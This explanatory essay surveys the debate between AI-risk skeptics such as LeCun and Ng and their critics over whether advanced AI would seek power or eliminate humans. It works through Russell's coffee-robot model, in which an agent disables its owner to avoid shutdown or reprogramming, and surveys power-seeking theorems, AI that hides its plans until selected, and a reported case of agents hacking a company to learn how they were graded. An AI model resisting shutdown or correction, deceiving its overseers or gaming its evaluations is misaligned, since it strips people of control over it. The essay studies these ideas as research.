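# Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and other machine-learning skeptics on whether AI would seek to eliminate humans

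## Who the skeptics are and what they deny

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Both reject the claim that advanced AI would seek to wipe out humanity. Other eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, accept that the danger is real. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) points out in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

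LeCun did pioneering work on convolutional neural networks, which made computers good at recognising images. He was chief AI scientist at Meta for years, and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris-based startup, and a professor at New York University. Ng was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, and later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. According to AI Fund's *Media Kit*, he now runs AI Fund, a studio that builds companies with entrepreneurs. He also founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI, and chairs the online education company Coursera.

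### The fear they answer

The fear concerns an AI far more capable than people, which many writers call a superintelligence. It does not depend on the AI hating anyone. Suppose a company puts an agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, in charge of its factories. An agent's objective is the quantity its developers build or train it to maximise or minimise, and this agent's objective is to maximise output. Output will be higher if nobody switches the agent off, and higher still if the agent controls more land and electricity.

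Staying switched on and gathering resources then become instrumental subgoals, which the agent pursues only because they help it reach another goal. People are an obstacle because they can switch the agent off, and because they occupy land and use electricity that the agent has other uses for. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a capable agent the same subgoals, such as survival and power.

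The story requires misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it, and it requires people to miss the gap or fail to close it. It does not require a drive to dominate, a built-in wish for power over others like that of some social animals. The story would end in a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not the systems kill them. Extinction is the worst form of takeover, and a good deal of skeptical argument is about extinction alone.

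### Three separate denials

People on both sides often run together three answers to this story:

- The timing claim: AI will not become that capable soon.
- The motive claim: a capable AI would have no reason to harm people.
- The correction claim: people would catch a bad motive and fix it before it did great damage.

Any one of these claims, if true, would prevent the feared outcome, though not for equally long. If only the timing claim is true, the problem returns once the machines are built. If the motive claim is true, it does not matter how capable they become. Someone who relies on the correction claim can admit that developers will make mistakes, but must show that people will remain quick and strong enough to fix them.

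LeCun has made all three claims. He expects machines to overtake people, so his case rests mainly on motive and correction. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, as he had also said at MIT in 2023. "We should welcome that not fear it," he added. The timing is less clear. He told The Next Web (2024) that "it's gonna take a while though", while Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him as optimistic that human-level AI could come within five to ten years. Even ten years is a short time, so timing alone cannot explain why he is not alarmed.

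His argument on timing is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one of the two calculations in the Harvard slides, each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 37 percent of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 percent of the time.

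The other calculation compares how much data an LLM and a four-year-old have taken in. The LLM learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and its two million optic nerve fibres each carry about ten bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or fifty times as much. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information for a system to learn how the world works from it.

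The error calculation has turned out to be a poor guide because it assumes that a system can never correct a mistake. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun himself describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He notes that if the output is a program or a proof, a computer can check it. In 2024 he had listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things LLMs were not good for. But in October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Those two exceptions are large fields, and the ones where answers are easiest to check. The comparison with the child concerns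 a different ability, understanding the physical world, which LeCun still finds badly lacking in today's systems.

LeCun told Manyika that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". He has two reasons. The first is that he thinks intelligence brings no drive to dominate. The second is his proposed design, objective-driven AI, in which a system uses a model of the world to plan actions that meet set objectives within guardrails. A guardrail is a term or constraint in the system's objective that rules out or penalises harmful actions.

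AMI Labs is his attempt to build machines that plan with such a model, and EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, quotes him as saying that they will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than LLMs. In 2024 he went further and wrote that LLMs "are not controllable" and that safety should come from design, not from fine-tuning, which is extra training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 statement. If that statement is right, his claim about correction applies only to the machines he hopes to build, not to the LLMs that companies are deploying.

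### The dispute from 2019 to 2026

LeCun set out the motive claim in 2019, in a *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. In February 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who disagrees with LeCun, debated Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from Russell's research centre, records that he defended the motion that the pursuit of "true AI" is among the gravest existential risks people now face. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.

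ChatGPT then brought the subject to a much larger public. On 22 June 2023 the same Canadian series filled Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall for a live debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) records that Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and LeCun and Mitchell against it. Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time, while LeCun granted that it would not, but expected people to keep it under control.

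*Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023) reports that audience votes before and after the debate showed a swing of three percentage points against the motion, and it names LeCun and Mitchell the winners. The audience as a whole still considered AI an existential threat, according to a headline that Munk Debates (2023) reposted a few days later. A three-point swing in one audience is small and is not evidence of which side was right.

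That autumn the argument turned to the motives of those warning about AI. Hinton had left Google in May to speak freely about the risks. With Bengio and 22 other experts, he called on companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Ng told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. LeCun did not go that far, writing in a post quoted by VentureBeat that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", though he thought they were wrong.

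In December 2023, Ng told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction over a century were roughly one in 10 million, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

The dispute flared up again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post reached 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reproduces Hubinger's post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Hubinger's figure is at least a million times Ng's, for a period a tenth as long. Both are personal judgements that cannot be checked against past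 cases.

On Bloomberg TV on 17 September, Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science". In an interview Fortune published on 1 October, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, nor about the summer's incidents with rogue agents. In Seoul on 12 October, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no machine with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule over people.

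### Skeptics with other grounds

Two more skeptics spoke up that autumn, each with their own objections. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, now works at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. He objects to the vocabulary. He told the newspaper *Libération* that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", harmless as a topic for private speculation but very harmful once it dominates public debate. In the interview (Cerf, 2026, in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he also summarizes Hinton's reasoning. As Jordan tells it, Hinton thinks researchers have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and pool what the copies learn, and the growth would be exponential.

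Jordan finds none of these steps credible. The copying, at least, is ordinary practice, since a company can run one trained model on as many machines as it can pay for. His objection therefore has to rest on the other steps. LeCun does not share this objection. He dislikes the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence specialised, and he told Manyika that he prefers "artificial super intelligence".

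Marcus accepts more of the story than Jordan does. He thinks superintelligence will presumably come, though it is not here yet, and he does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or any time soon. His main objection is that even if superintelligence arrives and has the motive, someone still has to explain how the two lead to the death of every human being, which is a separate issue from the claims about timing, motive and correction. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak. Ng similarly complains that nobody has shown a realistic path to extinction.

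The objection counts against Coxon's prediction for 2030, but less against the fear of takeover, since an AI could gain irreversible control and leave many people alive. Marcus does think AI is already doing harm. He also thinks a decade of talk about extinction has made the leading companies richer and concentrated power in their hands, which he calls highly dangerous in itself.

The skeptics also disagree about whether the people giving the warnings mean them. Marcus thinks that many do, and he defended Coxon against attacks on his character. Ng sees a publicity campaign meant to shape regulation, although Constantin's outlet looked into the wave of posts that followed Coxon's and found imitation rather than coordination. Jordan suspects the companies of preparing an excuse for future shareholders, namely that they missed their targets because they were busy saving humanity. LeCun calls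 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", which implies that Amodei is sincere. Whether the warnings are sincere does not settle whether the danger is real.

The skeptics have a financial stake in AI's success. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that LeCun's company, AMI, had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Ng's AI Fund has backing of over $370 million, and NACD's *Andrew Ng*, a profile from an association of company directors, lists him as a member of Amazon's board. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI sell the technology they warn about and could gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Marcus estimates that groups focused on the danger have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars.

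## Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

LeCun and Zador say that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and most of their opponents agree. The two sides disagree about whether a machine needs such a drive to be dangerous.

### Intelligence as a means

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), Zador and LeCun treat intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to reach a goal. It does not determine the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured those that survived and reproduced, so even the simplest organisms have a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun conclude that an AI can be intelligent without caring whether it survives, and can serve whatever goals people set.

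Zador and LeCun argue that people connect intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. Other intelligent animals are different. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over females, which Zador and LeCun take as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

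LeCun later made the same argument about people. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a post in which he wrote that humans will stay on top even when machines are smarter, because the people who dominate others are not the smartest. In another post, quoted by Futurism, he noted that political, business and military leaders often have staff smarter than themselves. Futurism also reports that he told the *Financial Times* that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he still said machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them".

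These examples show that high intelligence can exist without a wish for power. They are weaker evidence about a clever adviser who wants something the leader is blocking. In *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, an online discussion of LeCun's post, a commenter replies that even animals often seek dominance as a means to better mates or more food.

His best-known opponents also do not think that intelligence creates a wish for power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. As Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, this means an AI could be arbitrarily intelligent and still want only to make paperclips. The thesis also implies that intelligence does not make an AI kind. Yudkowsky listed it first among his claims when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say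 which ones he denied, and Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The argument from evolution is also incomplete, because natural selection may not be the only way to produce something that acts to preserve itself.

### A robot that fetches coffee

Russell described another way in the comments under LeCun's Facebook post about the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces those comments. Russell imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that lets the robot switch off the human. He wrote that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch off the robot.

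He uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for anything else, and there is a probability *p* = 0.01 that a human will switch it off before it can deliver the coffee. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p* = 0.99. If it disables the human, its reward is 1. The optimal policy is therefore to disable the human for a gain of 0.01, even though nothing in the model represents hostility, fear or a wish for power.

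Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate and might build robots to protect themselves. Let *r* be the probability that the attack fails and the robot gets nothing. Disabling the human is worth 1 − *r*, so the robot gains from it only when *r* < *p*, and a 2 percent risk of failure would deter this robot. This is a good objection for weak machines, but *r* depends on how well people can defend themselves, and it falls as the machine becomes more capable.

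Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that one of the things he is trying to avoid is a robot nobody can switch off, which would amount to a takeover without deaths.

LeCun's answer was that the motive ends with the task: once the robot has brought the coffee, you can turn it off. That is true of a single cup, although by then the robot has already disabled someone. It fails for a standing task, such as running a factory. Let the robot bring one coffee a day without end, and let each day's coffee count for 0.99 times as much as the one before. If nobody can switch the robot off, the total is

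1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Now suppose that from the second day there is a 1 percent chance each day that the human switches the robot off for good. Each day's term shrinks by a further factor of 0.99, and the total is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Disabling the human on the first day doubles the reward, so the robot would now accept a risk of failure of almost 50 percent, compared with 1 percent for the single cup.

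LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in goals do. He asked why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate if this is wrong. In Russell's model, a subgoal has no separate strength. Avoiding the off switch is worth exactly the reward that depends on it, which is 0.01 for the single cup and about 50 for the daily one. The orangutan is weak evidence because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from ruling others. LeCun could still be right about trained systems, though only tests of real models can settle that. Such systems are not perfect planners and may follow habits from training more reliably than they reason about how to reach a goal.

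The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, objects to the model's assumption about goals. A chess program tries to win, but it doesn't resist being unplugged just before checkmate. He thinks AI systems should have conditional goals, which they pursue only while running and always subject to further instructions. If the coffee robot received its full reward even when the human switched it off, it would gain nothing by disabling the human.

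A chess program is harmless partly because its calculations cover only the board. An agent that runs a factory needs a model of the people and machines around it, including those that can stop it. Boudry's remedy, like LeCun's guardrails, therefore depends on people getting the objective right.

### How common the incentive is

Russell chose his reward function, the rule that gives each state its reward, to make a point. His example proves that the incentive can arise but not that it is common. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared in its conference version in 2021, studied what happens when the environment stays fixed and the reward function varies. They define the power of a state *s* as

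POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\* is the expected total discounted reward from *s* onward under an optimal policy, and γ is the daily discount from the coffee example. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that reward. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

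Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of one such number. If it can move freely between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

The main theorems depend on swapping rewards between states. Suppose one action gives the agent all the options of another, under different labels, plus some extra ones. For each reward function that favours the action with fewer options, swapping rewards produces one that favours the action with more. The action with fewer options is therefore never favoured in more than half of the ways of shuffling the rewards.

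Shutdown leaves an agent with the fewest options. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown. If every state has a different reward, shutdown is the best choice in only one in 1,000 of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive is better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

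"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is a good reply to the charge that people who fear power-seeking AI are projecting human instincts onto machines. In its theorems, the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment. But the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense.

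Turner himself now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the system it trains. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour, the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so the finished system need not pursue reward.

Turner has also criticised arguments that count possible systems and assume that training will probably produce the most common kind. Nearly all functions that fit 992 solved four-digit additions give wrong answers to other additions, yet a neural network trained on those 992 learned to add numbers it had not seen. He still worries about people who build agents and set them to work on large projects.

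In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges the counting with a thought experiment. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the environment, and the theorems imply that most reward functions would send the agent there. People could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A more sensible reply is that a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, both in Dreamland and in the original shutdown case.

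Thorstad also questions how far an agent would go to gain power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and he finds no argument that shows this.

Gallow reaches a similar conclusion with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random, and asks which choices those desires make more likely. Sia tends to keep her present desires, leave less to chance, and prefer options that give her more choices later. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the first tendency in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

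Gallow finds no general tendency to survive or gather resources. In one of his examples, Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible choices, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Gallow and Thorstad have a strong case against the claim that a superintelligence would try to take over regardless of its goals. Their arguments are much weaker against Russell's example, in which the objective is known and rewards disabling the human. No company will choose an AI's objective at random. Companies will want agents for long-running work because it is profitable, and the coffee calculation shows that an agent has most to gain from staying switched on when doing such work. Thorstad's bank example shows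 that an agent would refuse this gain if it held other values strongly enough.

### Whether selection applies to AI after all

Zador and LeCun's premise about evolution may also be going out of date. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems are now subject to selection. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants spread more than others, and that copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to keep and copy the agents that help them beat their rivals, and expects those agents to take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

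He calls such traits selfish in a broad sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, uses the word for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI that automates a job and leaves people unemployed is selfish even if it does not know what a human is. Much ordinary software would also qualify, though hardly any of it resists being switched off.

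In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dogs vary and inherit traits too, but people decide which dogs breed and have bred many to be meek and obedient. AI developers likewise decide which systems to copy and release. Human selection does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for aggression.

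Competition also does not always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because customers and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it can fail in many more ways than an aircraft and its developers understand its workings less well. They answer that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, but acknowledge that some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

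A clever AI might behave well only until people select it. Boudry and Friederich respond that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Their response works as a reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but the coffee robot would have reason to hide its plan even without a selfish instinct.

They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision, they could come to resist shutdown much as weeds resist eradication. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who warn that evolving AI might become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. He thinks we are further from that scenario than they suggest.

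LLMs could also pick up human vices without being selected for them, because they learn from text by people who lie and manipulate. Boudry accepts in his Human Progress essay that a model can act out such behaviour and do real harm, whether or not it has any lasting desire to do so. LeCun's remark about hardwiring is therefore not reassuring enough, since developers can accidentally give a model dominating behaviour through its training text.

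### Harm without hostility

Yudkowsky's best-known remark on the subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ..." (Yudkowsky 2008, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*).

In the chapter, he discusses an AI with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its objective, and people would be raw material unless that objective took account of them. The nanotechnology matters because an AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips would have a practical reason to keep them alive.

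A later version, which Caplan quotes, is that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, because the AI gives up whatever else it could have done with their atoms. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people could build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. This would give even an indifferent AI a reason to stop them soon.

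An AI built without hatred or a drive to dominate is therefore safe only if it also values people's lives and freedom more than what it would gain by ignoring them.

Even a little concern for human welfare might be enough to stop an AI from eliminating people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying its competitors, since it may also place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. But an AI with only a little concern for people might still take away their ability to switch it off.

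Thorstad is more hopeful, because language models already show a good grasp of human values. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on the grounds that this would cause needless harm. This is mildly encouraging, but a chatbot's answer about an imaginary plan is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task.

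LeCun dismisses harm through indifference too. In a post quoted in the comments on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he called it "preposterous" to think that intelligent systems will inevitably dominate humans or destroy them through negligence. Gallow and Thorstad give him good grounds for rejecting "inevitably". But he added that such systems would have to be "specifically designed to do so", and Russell's robot is a counterexample, because its designer rewards it for fetching coffee and leaves the human's welfare out of the objective.

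## Can an AI's objective be made safe and corrected in time?

LeCun's main answer to the coffee robot is that nobody competent would build it. In a 2019 Facebook thread, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that the danger exists only in a fantasy world where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He added that carmakers fit brakes because a car without them would kill people. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could add new terms to the objective, attack the machine physically, or send another AI to stop it.

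### A penalty for disabling the human

Suppose the designer in the coffee model adds a penalty, worth *c* cups of coffee, for disabling the human. For a single cup, disabling the human is then worth 1 − *c*, and leaving the human alone is worth 0.99. Any penalty above 0.01 cups removes the motive to disable the human, so LeCun is right that a simple term is enough for this task.

The robot that brings coffee every day needs a penalty about 5,000 times as large. Disabling the human is worth 100 − *c*, and leaving the human alone is worth about 50, so *c* must exceed about 50. If the robot discounts future coffee less, so that each day's coffee counts for 0.999 times as much as the previous day's, these values become 1,000 − *c* and about 91, and *c* must exceed about 909. A penalty that works on short tasks can therefore fail when a company gives the same machine a longer task.

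If the designer plays it safe by setting *c* at a million, a robot that estimates a one in 500,000 chance of accidentally knocking someone out on its way across the room will stay where it is, because the expected loss from fetching one cup is two cups. Engineers can find a sensible value if they can estimate both the risks and the rewards.

A harder problem is that the penalty covers only the acts the designer specified. Zador's forcefield around the off switch disables nobody, so the robot incurs no penalty and gets the full 100. The same is true of a robot that persuades its owner never to use the switch. The designer can add penalties for these acts too, but Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, objected that there are too many such caveats to list. He added that companies have strong financial reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

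LeCun's argument also assumes competent developers, and his own comments in 2026 undermine that assumption. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. LeCun told Forlini that these agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that were "horribly designed". If he is right, one of the world's leading AI companies failed to build adequate safeguards.

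### Changing an objective after it causes harm

Russell said that people give machines the wrong objective all the time. One of his examples was social media software that picks whatever will get the most clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell answered that this proved his point. He said Facebook's platform was not very smart but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and the company had put the wrong objective into it.

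LeCun found the story unremarkable. He wrote that nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update an objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. Societies have done this for millennia with laws, which shape the behaviour of people, companies and governments. He expects AI to be much easier to control, because people can rewrite a machine's objective directly, whereas laws work only through the threat of punishment. Part of the objective should also be trainable, so that the people in charge of a machine can teach it to behave, as parents teach children.

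The Facebook case shows that engineers can correct a bad objective in a system that billions of people use. But direct access to the objective helps only if the machine does not block it, and the engineers could make the correction partly because software that ranks posts has no plan for stopping them. The coffee robot might have one. If its owner changes its objective from coffee to tea, it will bring no more coffee, which is as bad by its present objective as being switched off. A 1 percent daily chance of reprogramming therefore gives it the same reason to disable its owner as a 1 percent daily chance of shutdown.

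LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. People created corporations to make a profit, and by Russell's account, the fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of humanity. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim, and it also weakens the use of law as a precedent, since governments could have legislated against emissions the whole time. LeCun himself admitted that control of companies and governments occasionally fails, and called that a more immediate existential threat than AI.

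Bengio, who was moderating, thought the central issue was the gap that will remain between any written objective and what people want. A more capable agent is better at exploiting the gap, as powerful companies do when they act legally but immorally. When the agents were individual humans, mistakes did limited, local damage. More powerful agents can cheat more easily and do more harm, which leaves people less time to react.

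He suggested that a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem satisfied LeCun and Zador but not Russell. The number is only an illustration, but if failure meant extinction, a 0.1 percent chance of failure would mean an expected loss of about eight million lives. That would justify a large research effort even if LeCun's optimism were nearly right.

### AI that polices AI

LeCun's last resort is a machine designed solely to neutralise a rogue AI. He wrote that it "will win every time" if it has similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Russell remarked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took LeCun to mean that the defending machines would be armed and could also be misaligned. LeCun replied that they would resemble a police force with authority over AI systems only. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, he argued in Seoul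 in October 2026 that AI may eventually favour defenders of computer networks, since they usually have more resources than attackers and can share what they learn more openly.

The advantage in resources is a good argument as long as people control most of the computers, but "every time" is too strong. A specialised chess program wins because the rules of chess never change, whereas an attacker can choose a target and method the defender was not built for.

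Bengio raised the possibility of an AI clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objective. LeCun suggested having equally powerful AI systems set the objective, and compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where a generator produces outputs such as images and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that these judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps training against it, the generator tends to settle on a single kind of output that gets a high score. An AI that optimises against a fixed judge of good behaviour could likewise learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

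He also worried that even if good safeguards exist, someone might leave them out through carelessness or, more likely, greed for power. He thought this could be dangerous well before superintelligence. Of LeCun's defences, only physical attack and the policing AI could stop a machine whose owner did not want it to be safe.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell thinks developers cannot work out the right objective in advance and install it. He wants them to stop building machines that optimise a fixed, known objective. He argues that a machine should instead be uncertain about what people want, and should avoid disturbing parts of the world when it is unsure how much people value them.

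Uncertainty about its plan's value to its owner can give the coffee robot a reason to keep its off switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the plan is worth 1 to its owner and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −5, and that the owner knows which. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the plan's expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, the owner will stop the plan when it is bad, which raises the expected value to 0.9.

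This reason to leave the switch alone disappears if the robot becomes confident and the owner makes mistakes. If the robot is 99.9 percent sure that the plan is good, and the owner wrongly stops a good plan 1 percent of the time, going ahead regardless is now worth 0.994 and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.989. Russell's proposal is better than a fixed objective, but the machine must not become overconfident about what people want. Bengio liked the approach, though he thought it needed much more research.

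### How objective-driven AI chooses its actions

LeCun's proposal keeps objectives and builds the machine around them. The slides for LeCun's Harvard lecture describe objective-driven AI as a loop:

1. A perception module turns what the sensors detect into an estimate of the present state of the world, *s*₀.
2. A world model *f* predicts the state that would follow an imagined action: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Repeating this gives the expected results of a whole sequence of actions.
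3. A task cost *C* measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs *G* measure how unsafe each state along the way is.
4. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, and acts on it.

For a plan of *n* steps, the total is

C(*s*ₙ) + G(*s*₁) + G(*s*₂) + … + G(*s*ₙ).

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink. The short route has a task cost of 10, but it leads past a child, which adds a guardrail cost of 100. The longer route has a task cost of 14 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the longer route because its total cost is 14, compared with 110 for the short one. Engineers already use this method, called model predictive control, to run machines.

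Longer tasks need several levels of planning. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top-level objective is to reduce the distance to Paris. The subtask at the next level is to get to the airport, which requires going down to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level. Because outcomes are uncertain, the system can plan for either the average or the worst one.

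LeCun thinks this is safer than an LLM because the system checks what an action will do before taking it. He argues that nobody can be sure a system will behave safely if it cannot foresee the results of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he complained that the industry is building agents out of systems that cannot predict how their actions affect the world.

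His other complaint is about fine-tuning. He told Manyika that developers can train an LLM to answer common questions well, but that some of the infinitely many possible prompts will always be unlike anything in its training. In Seoul he said that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain an LLM's behaviour completely, since users can jailbreak it with prompts that get around its restrictions. When he said at the same event that developers can fine-tune LLMs against dangerous answers, he therefore seems to have meant that this reduces the danger without removing it.

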